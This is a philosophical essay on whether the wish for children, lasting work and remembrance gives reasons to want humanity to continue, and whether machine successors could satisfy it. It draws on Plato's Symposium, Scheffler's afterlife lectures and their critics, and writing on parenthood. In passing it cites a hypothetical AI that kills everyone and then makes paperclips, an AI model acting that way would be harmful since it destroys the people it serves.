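# Children, legacy and storytelling as reasons to want humanity to continue, and whether machine successors could satisfy them

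## What it means for humanity to continue, and what a machine successor would be

Many people want children who outlive them, work that lasts, and a place in a history that others go on living and telling. Each of these wishes gives them a reason to want humanity to continue, and philosophers have tried to work out exactly what each one is a wish for. A newer question is whether a future in which machines replace people, or run things for them, could still fulfil any of these wishes.

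### Diotima's speech

All three wishes appear together in Plato's *Symposium*, a Greek dialogue from the fourth century BC in which guests at a party take turns praising love. Socrates repeats what he once learned from a wise woman, Diotima of Mantinea (206c to 209e). She starts from the claim that love is wanting to possess the good forever. People die, so they can't do this directly, but they can give birth, in body or in soul, and reproduction is "what mortals have in place of immortality". She concludes that a lover wants immortality along with the good.

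She supports this by comparing having a child to what happens within a single life, where, she argues, nothing about a person stays the same. People keep losing and replacing their hair, flesh and bones, as well as their opinions, desires and fears. They also forget what they know, and studying replaces the lost memory with a new one, so the knowledge only seems to be the same. On this view, a mortal thing lasts by replacement throughout its life, and having a child continues that process after death.

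Some people, in Diotima's phrase, are pregnant in body. They have children and through them get, "as they think", immortality, remembrance and happiness for all time. Others are pregnant in soul and give birth to wisdom and virtue. They include poets such as Homer and Hesiod, inventive craftsmen, and above all lawgivers such as Lycurgus, the legendary founder of Sparta's laws, and Solon, who made laws for Athens. Diotima claims that everyone would rather have offspring like theirs than human children, and that people have put up shrines to such men for their works but never yet to anyone for having sons and daughters. She also sees the wish for a place in a story in heroes. On her account, Alcestis would not have died for her husband Admetus, nor Achilles gone to his death after his friend Patroclus, without expecting people to remember their virtue forever.

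In Ademollo's close translation of the key sentence (208a–b), from *On Plato's Conception of Change* (2018), a mortal thing survives because, as it ages and passes away, it leaves behind "something else new such as itself was" to take its place. An offspring must therefore be new and different from its parent, come from the parent, take the parent's place, and be such as the parent was. The last requirement is difficult to apply because Diotima never specifies in what respect the two must be alike.

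Obdrzalek (2010) argues in *Moral Transformation and the Love of Beauty in Plato's Symposium* that a poem or a law, unlike a human child, is not the same sort of thing as its parent. One could reply that the poem resembles its author's thoughts, or that the real offspring are the readers' souls, which the poem makes more like the author's. But Diotima repeatedly calls the poems and laws themselves the offspring, so her favourite examples, taken strictly, fail her own test.

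The difficulty in Plato's account also applies to machines. If likeness means belonging to the same biological kind, no machine can be anyone's offspring, and neither can the *Iliad* or the laws of Solon. If carrying on somebody's thoughts or virtues is enough, a machine might qualify. It might even do better than a poem, since a poem cannot know or want anything and a machine perhaps could. The speech does not settle which reading is right, but both exclude a machine that merely appears after people have gone and carries on none of their thoughts or virtues.

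### What causes a wish and what justifies it

Diotima also asks where the wish comes from (207a–c). Wild animals go hungry to feed their young, and the weakest will fight the strongest to protect them. She says that reasoning might explain why human parents do such things, but not why animals do. So she looks for a cause common to both, and finds it in mortal nature, which seeks to live forever as far as it can. A biologist today would instead say that animals which cared for their young left more descendants. Both answers explain how the wish came to exist, but not whether it is good to have or sensible to act on. Justifying it would require showing that its object is worth wanting and that the person who has it is not making some mistake.

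Obdrzalek's reading of the speech illustrates how far apart the two can be. She finds it plausible that the urge to have children and the drive for fame both come from the hope of conquering death by leaving something behind. But she thinks this hope fails by its own standard, because the aim was to possess the good forever, and a dead parent possesses nothing, however well the children are doing. People leave heirlooms to their children because they feel they will go on owning them that way, which Obdrzalek attributes to an error of reasoning. Families also die out, and later generations lose or forget poems. On her interpretation, Plato knew all this and meant the speech partly as a criticism of people who seek immortality through offspring. He also believed in another kind of survival. In *The philosopher's reward*, Obdrzalek points out that he argues in several other dialogues, including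 the *Phaedo* and the *Timaeus*, that every soul is imperishable.

The objection is strong against someone who wants children in order not to die, but it seems much weaker against someone who fully expects to be gone and still wants there to be children, or readers. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, defends a wish of roughly this second kind. He argues that it does not matter, from an abstract and impersonal standpoint, when humanity disappears, but that people want successors who will think about them and their work, much as they want children to leave behind something they value. In his view, this desire can be a central and virtuous part of an ethical life, though people can also take it to pathological lengths. If Lenman is right, the justification is personal and local, and there is no point in looking for it in a grand narrative of the species.

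The distinction between the cause of a wish and its justification also matters for machine successors. Even if people want children because that wish spread their ancestors' genes, it does not follow that parents want to spread their genes, or that only something with those genes could give them what they want. Nor does it follow that a machine could, since that depends on what parents want from having children.

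### Kinds of extinction

The idea that machines might succeed humans is older than the computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper. He wrote that people were creating their own successors, and that machines would one day keep humans much as humans keep horses and dogs. Butler ended by calling for war on the machines, but later writers were friendlier to the idea. In *Mind Children* (1988), which Émile P. Torres (2023) quotes at some length in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, the roboticist Hans Moravec cheerfully foresees a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *Scientific American* in 1994 that robots would inherit the earth as our children. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a philosophical commentary from 2024, names both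 men as early proponents of the view that replacing humans with machines could be desirable.

Whether the events they describe amount to human extinction depends on the definition. Torres, a philosopher and a severe critic of this tradition, distinguishes three kinds. Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. Final extinction happens when the species dies out and leaves no successors, so if people disappeared and machines carried on, the extinction would be terminal but not final. Normative extinction happens when there are successors but they lack something that successors ought to have. One of Torres's examples is a race of machines that do science, write poetry and go to bars but have no phenomenal consciousness, meaning there is nothing it is like to be them. Another is an AI that kills everyone and then just makes paperclips. It counts as a successor merely because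 it comes after people, so even this outcome would not be final extinction.

Terms for extinction vary. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* uses "terminal extinction" for a case in which the population falls to zero for good and no successors remain, which is final extinction on the definitions above. It also uses "phyletic extinction" for a case in which *Homo sapiens* turns into a new posthuman species.

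"Humanity" is at least as hard to define. Most people take human extinction to mean the end of our species, but Torres (2025) observes in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that many futurists also count any successors as human, including entirely nonbiological ones. Some of these futurists add a condition, for instance that the successors have a moral status comparable to ours. Under this wider definition, the last member of our species could die without humanity going extinct. Two people can therefore agree that humanity must survive while one wants to preserve the species and the other would be glad to see something better replace it.

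Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, attributes the wider usage to Nick Bostrom, who defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Toby Ord, who would extend the term to any new kinds of moral agents that humans gave rise to. Her own definition is narrower and requires human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. By that standard, humanity ends when machines replace people, even if the machines can do everything that people can. It also ends when a catastrophe leaves only a man and a woman who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population, or when everyone alive leads a wretched life.

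Both definitions seem to assume too much for this report. Bostrom's comes close to guaranteeing that a machine could stand in for people, and Finneron-Burns's rules it out. This report uses "humanity" in the plain sense of the human beings who exist now or will exist, which leaves the question open.

### Transformed people and machines built from scratch

A machine successor is an artificial being, or a society of them, that takes humanity's place. This could happen in two ways. People might turn themselves into machines, most obviously by uploading. Bostrom, whom Finneron-Burns quotes, describes an upload as a mind moved from a brain to a computer that emulates the brain's computational processes, with memories, skills, values and consciousness intact if all goes well. Or people might build artificial minds that did not begin as human minds, and then die out.

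Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the current vocabulary hides this difference. Successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place. Torres argues that journalists use the word only for people who welcome autonomous machines built from scratch. Many people in the technology industry reject that idea but still want posthumans to replace our species, as long as the posthumans are extensions of themselves, humans transformed by merging with machines or uploading their minds. A reader who has heard only about successionism may well assume that its opponents all want *Homo sapiens* to last.

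The distinction is real and useful, but some of what Torres builds on it is less secure. Torres allows that one could want posthumans to come into existence without wanting them to replace anybody (the "coexistence view"), but calls this totally implausible because posthumans would have no reason to keep useless people who use up resources. Torres relies heavily on this forecast about beings that do not yet exist when classing people as favouring extinction who have never called for it. Torres grants, for example, that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, would probably never say in public that the species should die out.

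How much it matters whether people become machines or are replaced by them depends on what one cares about. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* describes a "benign" form of extinction in which humanity disappears but the individuals who made it up do not, because they have become something else. If uploading preserves a person, a mother who uploads can still care about her daughter, and a novelist can finish the book. If people instead build machines and die, the mother and the novelist are gone. Whether an upload would be the same person is disputed, so it is also disputed whether they would survive uploading. For Finneron-Burns, humanity ends whether or not they do.

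### Three futures

People who are asked whether extinction would be bad are likely to talk about the dying. Torres separates Going Extinct, the process with whatever suffering and early death it involves, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. The wishes for children, lasting works and a continuing story mostly concern Being Extinct, so it helps to imagine cases in which Going Extinct does no harm. The three cases below are hypotheticals for testing those wishes, not predictions.

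The empty future is final extinction, in which humanity ends and nothing that thinks or values comes after it. The libraries may stand for some centuries with nobody to read the books.

In the replacement future, humanity ends peacefully, perhaps because people gradually stop having children, and machine successors carry on. This is terminal extinction but not final extinction. The description leaves open whether the machines are conscious, how much they resemble people, and whether they take any interest in what people did, because how we judge this future may depend on those details. Unless stated otherwise, the machines were built separately and are not uploaded people.

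In the dependent future, people live on but no longer lead, because machines make the decisions and do most of the important work. The human species survives, so this is not extinction on the ordinary definition. The closest case in Finneron-Burns is a variant of one she calls the Stupid Virus, in which people rely on technology so heavily that they lose their intelligence. They can no longer manage complex language, art or science, and she suspects that many would deny that humanity had survived. People in the dependent future need not decline in this way. They may be as clever as anyone now alive and may live very comfortably, much as Butler imagined.

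In these last two cases, one of Diotima's two kinds of offspring could continue without the other. People in the dependent future go on having children, but it is unclear whether any of them could still be a lawgiver like Solon when machines draft the laws and decide which to adopt. In the replacement future, no more human children are born, but there may be a great many new poems and laws.

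## How present lives depend on people who come later

The heroes and poets in Diotima's speech want something of theirs to outlast them. In his Berkeley lectures *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) argues that people's present lives depend on the future much more deeply than this desire suggests. He claims that many of the things people care about now matter to them only because they assume that others will go on living after they die. He calls this continued life of others the "afterlife", or the collective afterlife. He means nothing supernatural by it, and himself believes that death is the end.

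Hardly anyone doubts that there will be people around in fifty years, so the assumption is hard to notice. Scheffler imagines that it is false and asks what else would be lost. His conclusions concern how "we" would react, meaning himself and anyone who shares his attitudes, primarily people who do not expect to survive their own deaths.

### The asteroid

Scheffler imagines a person who knows that they will live a normal lifespan, but that a giant asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their death. He thinks few people would be indifferent to this just because they would not be there to see it, which suggests that people care about more than their own experiences. He also thinks few would start weighing the end of love and creativity against the end of torture and genocide. He takes this as a sign that people do not simply want whatever outcome is best. A consequentialist could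 reply that people immediately conclude that the losses outweigh the gains. Scheffler finds that implausible but does not argue against it.

Most people would feel dismay, partly because the asteroid would destroy everyone and everything they love. Scheffler thinks this reflects a conservatism about value, a disposition to want valued things to last. On his account, valuing a library, for example, involves believing it is valuable, feeling emotions about what happens to it, regarding those emotions as deserved, and treating what happens to it as a source of reasons to act. People can't act on those reasons after they die, so they write wills and hope that others will look after the things they cared about. The asteroid would make those hopes futile.

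Knowing about the asteroid would also affect what people do while they are still alive. A scientist looking for a cure for cancer may be decades from success, and most of a cure's value would come from sparing many people over a long time. The asteroid could strike before the cure is found, and if it didn't, it would still limit how many people benefit. Scheffler expects the scientist to see less reason to continue, to care less about the results, and perhaps to stop believing that the research is worthwhile. He expects the same for much work in technology, political activism and environmental protection. He is less sure about novelists, historians and theoretical physicists, who aren't trying to cure anything but usually have some audience in mind.

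Scheffler agrees that it is irrational to pursue a goal one knows to be out of reach, so it makes sense that cancer researchers would lose their motivation if they knew humanity would soon end. He finds it surprising that the prospect of their own deaths doesn't have the same effect, since they already know they will probably die before anyone finds a cure.

### A personalized relation to the future

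Scheffler also asks why people want at least some of those they love to outlive them. Obvious reasons include not wanting a friend to die young and escaping the grief by dying first. He suspects another reason is that people who die in the middle of friendships and family ties can picture the future as a place where others remember them and where they would still have belonged had they lived. He calls this a "personalized relation to the future". It makes the time after death seem "more like a party one had to leave early" than a room full of strangers.

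Groups, like individuals, can provide this relation. Someone who belongs to a nation or a people can expect it to survive for centuries, even if nobody in it will remember them personally. Wanting to belong in the future differs from wanting valued things to last, but the same thing often satisfies both wishes. Traditions, for example, preserve values and lead future people to share them.

The wish Scheffler describes rests on no false belief, because people can have it without thinking that they will survive death. He can therefore answer a sceptic who might object that being remembered by friends doesn't keep anyone alive, and that the friends will soon die too. Obdrzalek makes a similar criticism of people who seek immortality through offspring, but they have a weaker answer to it. Scheffler also sets evolutionary explanations aside, because people really do want descendants even if natural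 selection explains why.

### The last generation

The asteroid scenario combines several losses, and horror at the violent deaths of one's family could easily overwhelm every other reaction. To remove that horror, Scheffler turns to the infertility scenario, which he takes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992). The novel takes place in 2021, more than twenty-five years after the last recorded birth. Everyone alive can live a normal lifespan, but no one will come after them. James imagines a rise in suicide and a universal boredom that spreads like a disease. People lose interest even in sex, so the government opens pornography shops to revive it. Her narrator, an Oxford don, still tries to enjoy books, wine and nature, but rarely succeeds.

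Universal infertility would kill nobody early, so fear for particular people cannot explain despair over it. Nor can people be mourning particular future individuals, since those who will never be born have no identities. Attachments to particular nations and traditions could still explain some of the despair, because these would die out sooner than people had expected. But Scheffler thinks the infertility case shows more clearly than the asteroid case how the end of humanity itself would affect people.

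Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture" is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to engage in them, and become emotionally detached from them. He finds the conjecture plausible and hopes his audience will too, but he stipulates that it is true rather than proving it. The conjecture doesn't depend on every detail of James's story. Scheffler also raises the possibility that even an excellent meal might offer less in a world without a future, because our idea of a whole human life may assume that the life has a place in a chain of generations.

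Scheffler points out that everyone now alive will be dead before very long, yet no government treats this as an emergency. If no more people were going to be born, he argues, everyone would regard it as a catastrophe. He concludes that, in certain respects, the arrival of strangers who do not yet exist matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love.

The despair might simply come from the shock of disappointed expectations, since people have always known that they will die, whereas James's characters grew up expecting humanity to go on. Scheffler replies that people who had known from childhood that they were the last generation would probably lack confidence in their activities from the start. This seems a reasonable guess, but he has no more evidence for it than his opponents have for their view.

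### Three kinds of dependence

In the second lecture, Scheffler separates three claims about how things that matter might depend on later people. The attitudinal dependency thesis is that many things would matter less to us if we lost our confidence that others will live on. The evaluative dependency thesis is that the value of those things depends on whether others actually will live on, whatever anybody believes. The justificatory dependency thesis is that we have good reason to attach importance to things only if others actually will live on.

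The afterlife conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal thesis. To argue for the evaluative and justificatory theses, Scheffler imagines an all-powerful being who offers to help the inhabitants of the infertile world. It could restore both the future generations and people's justified belief in them, or give people a drug that induces only the belief. Either would make people's activities matter to them again. But he expects us to regard the drug as worse, because those who took it would be mistaken to care about their activities as they did. If so, we tacitly accept both theses.

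Scheffler admits that people can tacitly accept things that are false. He thinks people would be right to lose confidence in the value of cancer research, or of work meant to keep a community going, but he is undecided about intellectual work. If a historian in the infertile world stops seeing the value of his planned research on Bulgarian military history, he might be making a mistake, or he might be discovering that its value always depended on its place in a continuing human history. Scheffler is tempted by the second answer.

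He also lists exceptions, such as relief from severe pain, which would matter as much as ever, and friendship, which would probably keep much of its importance. Putting a hotel on a square in Monopoly would matter to the players exactly as much as before, because it never mattered outside the game. These exceptions make it difficult to accept one of his stronger claims, that the very idea of things mattering can keep a secure place in our thinking only if humanity has a future. If pain and friendship would still matter, the idea would still have plenty of uses.

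### Whether people would recover

Scheffler's lectures appeared in 2013 as *Death and the Afterlife*, with replies by four philosophers. One of them, Susan Wolf, accepts that approaching extinction would disorient people at first, but sees no good reason why they should not eventually "snap out of it". They could still create beauty, gain wisdom and help one another. She reaches this view partly by considering Alvy Singer, a character in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, who at nine stops doing his homework because the universe will one day break apart. Almost everybody finds this funny. Scheffler thinks Alvy would have a point if the end were due soon after his own natural death. Wolf instead concludes that if a distant end is no reason to give up on homework, a nearer end need not be a reason either.

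Harry Frankfurt, in *How the Afterlife Matters*, argues that people value music, friendship and creative activity partly for their own sake, and he thinks painting pictures and writing novels would keep their importance even if nobody came later. Scheffler could agree about friendship, and he leaves the arts open. The disagreement is over how much of a novel's value lies in writing it and in its present readers, and how much in belonging to a literature that continues. People may well differ about this, as Frankfurt expects them to respond differently to the end of human life.

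The infertility scenario might even count against Scheffler. People in an infertile world could change what they valued without losing all their values, as people already do when they retire or emigrate. Such a world is also frightening partly for reasons that have little to do with posterity. Its last few inhabitants would be lonely, for example, but contemporaries can meet the need for company. If the infertility scenario fails, Scheffler cannot rely on the asteroid scenario alone, because he needs the infertility scenario to rule out the possibility that people are only grieving for their families.

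These replies leave open both how people would react and how they ought to react. Timmerman takes up the second question in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*. He imagines Alice, an artist who is carving an ice sculpture for a single evening's exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and the guests may not photograph it or discuss it with anyone else. Halfway through, Alice learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will still enjoy the sculpture as much as she expected, so Timmerman thinks she would be misguided to value it less because the tradition of sculpting is going to end. The example is persuasive about Alice, but her sculpture was never going to outlast the exhibition, whereas a novelist who hoped for readers in the next century would lose those readers.

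Timmerman argues more broadly that most people could make up for what they lost. He calls a person compensated if new projects make their life at least as valuable as they had reasonably expected it to be. He points out that most jobs mainly serve people who already exist, and that people in despair would need many more therapists. People could also stop saving resources for later generations. Above all, they could fight extreme poverty, which would save hundreds of lives without requiring a distant future. He limits his claim to cases where society does not collapse and most people still have many years to live. He also grants that these opportunities would dwindle as the population shrank, so the youngest people would be the hardest to compensate.

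In his view, even fully compensated people would have something to lament. He compares them to a family who spend years studying art for a trip to the Louvre, which burns down the night before their visit. They tour Paris by bicycle instead and have a better holiday than the museum would have given them. They are right to be glad of the holiday and also sorry about the paintings and the wasted preparation. Someone who has built a life around the hope of becoming a parent could find other good things to do in an infertile world and still mourn the children they never had. This seems the most convincing part of his case, and it suggests that a wish can matter a great deal to a person even when a good life does not depend on fulfilling it.

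### Comparing ourselves with later people

Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, raises a different kind of objection to Scheffler's claim that later people matter more to us than our own survival. Hiller argues that the infertility scenario in James's novel combines two losses, since there will be no future generations and everyone now alive will also die. The scenario therefore cannot show which loss is worse.

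Hiller illustrates the mistake with made-up numbers. In the example, a world where present people live on indefinitely and new generations keep arriving is worth 11,000 to us. Our own world, where present people die but generations continue, is worth 10,000, and James's world, which has neither, is worth 100. Losing our own indefinite survival lowers the value by 1,000, and then losing future generations lowers it by 9,900, so later people seem to matter nearly ten times as much as our own survival. But this comparison works only if the two goods have separate values that we can add together. A traveler crossing a desert with no water might have a basket of apples and oranges. Losing the apples is a nuisance, and losing the oranges after that is fatal. That doesn't show that oranges are more valuable than apples, because losing the oranges first would make the apples seem more valuable.

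A proper comparison requires knowing the value of a fourth world, in which present people live on indefinitely and nobody new is born. Hiller conjectures that many people would prefer this world to ours, and asks philosophers to work with social scientists to test that. Some supporters of uploading hope for roughly this kind of world.

Scheffler does offer one direct choice, saying he would rather die sooner and have humanity survive than live longer as the only human on earth. That preference could partly reflect a wish to avoid loneliness, so he mentions a variant, suggested by the philosopher Niko Kolodny, in which humanity perishes only when you die at a ripe old age. Someone who would still give up years of life for humanity's survival in this case is not merely afraid of living alone. But the variant compares a few years of one person's life with everyone who would come later, so it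 doesn't give the value of Hiller's fourth world.

Mark Johnston, reviewing the book for Boston Review, objects that Scheffler describes the end of humanity vividly but barely describes the deaths of our families. He proposes a fairer test, in which everyone you care about is in a prison that bombs will destroy in an hour. If you free them, a doomsday device will wipe out humanity once they have all died natural deaths. The numbers are still uneven, since a little benevolence towards billions of future strangers might outweigh love for a few hundred people. Johnston complicates the case further to correct for this, then admits that he doesn't know how he would choose.

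He also doubts that a condition for caring about things must matter more than the things themselves. Nothing would matter without the Big Bang, yet no one cares more about the Big Bang than about their children. Scheffler had anticipated a version of this objection about oxygen. He answers that later people, unlike oxygen, matter to us in their own right, and that we would see their absence as a reason for other things to matter less. That distinguishes them from oxygen, but it does not show how much they matter in their own right compared with the people we love.

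Together, Hiller and Johnston seem to defeat the claim that future strangers matter more to us than we matter to ourselves. The dependency theses could still be true without that claim, because people who know they will die could need later generations to sustain many of their activities, even if they would give up those generations to live indefinitely.

### The Ponzi scheme

Johnston's best-known objection is to the dependency itself. He thinks that anyone who accepts Scheffler's reasoning should go further than Scheffler and say that our lives need a future of a certain quality. If later people spent their whole lives in gangster feuds, or as docile food for aliens, Johnston would find that at least as demoralizing as extinction. So in his view the underlying claim should be that human beings can live lives full of things they value only if some later human beings do too.

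If a life can have value only when other lives of value come after it, then nobody has ever lived a life of value unless humanity lasts forever. Otherwise there will be a last generation with nobody after it, so its members cannot live lives of value. The generation before them is then followed only by lives without value, so it fails the condition too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, back to the first human beings. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money and collapses when new ones stop arriving.

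He thinks the conclusion is plainly false, because human lives have already contained much joy that did not need anyone's later approval. People enjoy food, conversation, music, making love and raising children, and their enjoyment is a fitting response to these things whatever happens later. Even the last people might be grateful for what humanity had been given.

The argument depends on the claim that present lives can have value only if valuable lives follow them. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher reports the philosopher Antti Kauppinen's reply that the dependence is only partial. A cure for cancer that benefits ten generations is well worth finding, even if there is no eleventh.

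A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that half the maximum value of each generation's lives does not depend on later generations, and that the other half is proportional to the value of the next generation's lives. If V(n) is the value of generation n's lives as a share of the maximum, then V(n) = ½ + ½V(n+1). Nobody follows the last generation, so its lives have half the maximum value. The generation before has three quarters, the one before that seven eighths, and the tenth from the end about 99.9 per cent. One half is an arbitrary choice, but the damage fades as one goes back in time whenever the share that depends on the next generation is below one.

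Partial dependence would also explain why Alvy Singer should do his homework. Scheffler thinks people are calm about humanity's distant end because they cannot fit billions of years into the frame in which they judge what matters. That may be true, but it leaves unclear whether they are right to be calm. If the dependence is partial, they are right, but the last generations really would be worse off, as Danaher accepts. Timmerman would reply that those generations could still find compensating projects.

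### A doomed game and a poll

Nobody can run the infertility scenario as an experiment, and even the closest substitutes differ from it considerably. Ah Reum Kang and colleagues (2017), in *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped*, analysed about 270 million records of player actions in a trial version of the online role-playing game ArcheAge. The players knew the company would delete all their characters when the trial ended. The researchers found no general breakdown in behaviour, although a few players became more likely to kill others. But as the end approached, players largely stopped completing quests and raising their characters' levels.

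This fits the modest part of Scheffler's view, that people lose interest in projects whose payoff they will never see, but we can learn little from it about the rest. Each player's character vanished at the same moment as everyone else's, so the study cannot separate the effect of one's own end from the effect of other people's. Hiller finds the same difficulty in the novel. The players also had lives outside the game to return to. And on Scheffler's account, what matters inside a game never depended on humanity's future.

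The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a more recent poll of 3,008 registered voters in the United States, conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of these, 27 per cent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all the voters polled, left AI out of their top two.

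The poll lacks the answers needed to test Scheffler's conjecture, although it seems to count against him that millions of people apparently expect humanity to end and carry on with their lives. The figures give no date for the extinction, and he accepts that people can live comfortably with a distant one. Choosing political priorities is also different from losing confidence in one's own work, and somebody might leave AI off the list because they think no politician can do anything about it. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. If he is right, people who tick "likely" are far less convinced of extinction than James's characters are. The poll does suggest that a vague belief in extinction is not enough to demoralize people, which is consistent with the afterlife conjecture.

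### Humans, persons, or people who share our values

Scheffler briefly considers machines when he responds to a selfish explanation of the despair, which is that the youngest people in an infertile world would be upset only because nobody would look after them in old age. He supposes that "thoughtfully preprogrammed caregiver robots" could guarantee their comfort. If the selfish explanation were complete, the robots would let people face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths. Scheffler finds this incredible. He is surely right that good nursing would not be enough, but these robots care about nothing and carry nothing on, so the example leaves open how people would feel about machines that did.

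His next footnote, the thirteenth, comes much closer to that question. He asks whether what matters to us is the survival of human beings or of persons, a category that many philosophers think could include other species. Suppose we knew that human beings were about to disappear, but that a new species of nonhuman persons would suddenly emerge. If this restored our confidence in the value of our activities, perhaps we need only persons, human or not; otherwise, perhaps we need humans in particular. Or perhaps we care about neither, and want people who share our values and seek to continue our traditions and ways of life. In that case, nonhuman persons who held our values could serve equally well, and the survival of humans who had lost those values would not help.

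Scheffler calls these empirical questions that are extremely difficult to answer. He thinks most of us hope that later generations will share our most important values. But we also want human beings to survive knowing that their values will change, sometimes in ways we would dislike, so he argues that shared values cannot be all we care about. The nonhuman persons might offer some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours. He doubts that their arrival would seem as good to us as the survival of our own species, partly because he doubts they would give us a personalized relation to the future.

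This ranks the replacement future above the empty future and below one in which humanity continues, at least if the machines are persons. Scheffler's reason may be weaker for machines than for the species he imagines. His nonhuman persons appear suddenly, with no stated connection to anyone, whereas people would have made the machines, and some of the machines might have known and worked with the last human beings. It is far from obvious that this would be enough for the last people to feel that they had left a party early, among friends, but Scheffler says the consolation would depend partly on a shared history.

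Seana Valentine Shiffrin, another commentator in the book, gives a reason to find the replacement future more consoling than Scheffler does. She asks whether we want to preserve the particular things we value or the practice of valuing itself. Some valuable things ought to end, and values change over time without anyone despairing, so the loss of particular valued things does not seem to explain the horror of doomsday. She suggests that we are dismayed because no one would value anything or act on reasons any more, and because the things we care about would disappear for no reason or for bad ones. She would find the end of humanity less troubling if a later rational species appreciated what we had valued and why. Intelligence alone would not meet this condition, so a machine that killed everyone and then merely made paperclips would not qualify.

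Timmerman's reasons for lament also apply differently to the empty future and the replacement future. He describes a Planet X where, according to overwhelming evidence, intelligent beings will soon appear and flourish for hundreds of millions of years. Then we learn that a black hole will destroy the planet first. He argues that we should be sorry, even though those beings would never have shared our history or way of life, because the universe will contain much less good than we had reason to expect. By the same reasoning, we have a reason to lament the empty future that may not apply to the replacement future, provided that the machines' lives were as good as the human lives they replaced. But this covers only the impartial loss, and a person who had planned for years to become a parent has lost just as much whether or not machines flourish afterwards.

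In *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, Metz (2016) argues that we have reason to care about humanity's fate because we are attached to humanity, not because our lives get their meaning from contributing to its future. If machines put our contributions to good use, that alone would not satisfy this attachment.

In the dependent future, humans survive, so Scheffler's preference for our own species is satisfied, and people can expect friends and relatives to outlive them. Johnston's demand that later lives be full of value is harder to meet. He would ask whether people in that future still did things worth caring about or were only well looked after, like the old people with their robots.

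Scheffler deliberately avoids making children central to his argument. He says children are one of the main ways people come to feel at home in the future, but that friends, communities and traditions can do the same for people without children. This makes his theory more general, but it doesn't explain what parents want that a friend or a nation could not give them.

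## Children: what makes someone a descendant

People who want children may want to pass on their genes, to love and bring up a person, to have someone take after them, or to have someone remember them. One child often satisfies all of these wishes, so we need less typical cases to see what each wish is for.

Adoption is the most familiar of these cases. Rulli (2014), in *Preferring a Genetically-Related Child*, assumes for the sake of argument that people who want to be parents have a duty to adopt, because the world has at least 16.2 million documented orphans. She concludes that preferring a genetic child isn't a good enough reason to override that duty, except possibly for women who want to experience pregnancy.

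The wish for someone to love and raise gives no reason to prefer a genetic child. Rulli cites a meta-analysis of 39 studies, which found that children adopted before their first birthday were as securely attached as other children. The wish to live on through a child gives little reason either. An adopted child can learn the family's language and keep its customs, and a parent's genetic contribution shrinks quickly over the generations. A child has half of a parent's genes, a grandchild has a quarter, and after ten generations the share is about one in a thousand.

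Resemblance is harder to dismiss, because many people want a family likeness deeper than a shared nose, which Rulli thinks trivial. She suspects that they value the likeness only as a sign of the genetic tie. If a couple learned that a particular adopted child would look more like them than their genetic child would, they probably wouldn't adopt instead. People also tend to notice only the likenesses they expect. They readily say that a girl looks like her father but are slower to see that a black child looks like her white mother.

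Some parents hope instead for a similar temperament or talent. Rulli imagines two musicians who long for a musical child and have one with no gift for music. Good parents must be able to accept this without disappointment, and she doubts anyone could if having a musical child were central to their life. She allows parents to be less flexible about some things, such as bad moral character.

Rulli holds these wishes to a very demanding standard, which is whether they can justify leaving a baby in an institution. A wish can fail that test and still be perfectly reasonable. In the replacement future, where humanity ends peacefully and machines carry on, no orphan is waiting for a home, and people lose the chance to raise any human child at all. Her arguments do suggest that most of what parents want has little to do with genes, so a machine's lack of genes would not be enough to disqualify it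 as a descendant. But she emphasizes instead that parents love a child and bring it up in their own ways, and few people who build machines do anything like that.

### What makes a child one's own

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone a parent. Some say it is the genetic tie, and others say it is pregnancy, the intention to create and raise a child, or actually raising one. Bayne and Kolers (2003) defend a pluralist account, on which there is more than one way to become a parent. They also separate natural from legal parenthood. Being a natural parent gives someone an initial claim to parental rights and an initial liability for parental responsibilities, but does not guarantee custody.

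To compare these accounts, imagine a woman whose donated egg gave another family a daughter. She later adopted a son, taught one pupil the violin for ten years and published a novel. She now helps train a language model, a computer system that learns to produce text by processing enormous amounts of human writing.

| | Genes | Pregnancy | Intention | Upbringing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter from the donated egg | Yes | No | No, she meant another family to have a child | No |
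| Adopted son | No | No | Only from the adoption onwards | Yes |
| Pupil | No | No | No | In part |
| Novel | No | No | She meant to write it, but not to raise anyone | No |
| Language model | No | No | She and her colleagues meant to make it, probably as a product | Training is a little like it |

The accounts based on genes and pregnancy exclude the language model, but they also exclude the adopted son. An account that includes him but excludes the model must be based on something he has that the model lacks.

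Velleman (2005), in *Family History*, defends the importance of genetic ties without appealing to the mystique of blood. He argues that much of people's self-knowledge is a sense of being "like this" that they can't put into words. Relatives let them see themselves from outside, as a mirror does, and show what someone can make of a similar temperament. Knowing relatives also helps parents understand their children. Velleman says he would never have understood his daughter if he hadn't known her uncles.

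He objects to anonymous egg and sperm donation. He approves of adoption because it gives a family to a child who already needs one, whereas donation deliberately creates a child who will never know one side of her family. On his view, if the woman in the example gave her egg anonymously, she wronged her genetic daughter but not her adopted son.

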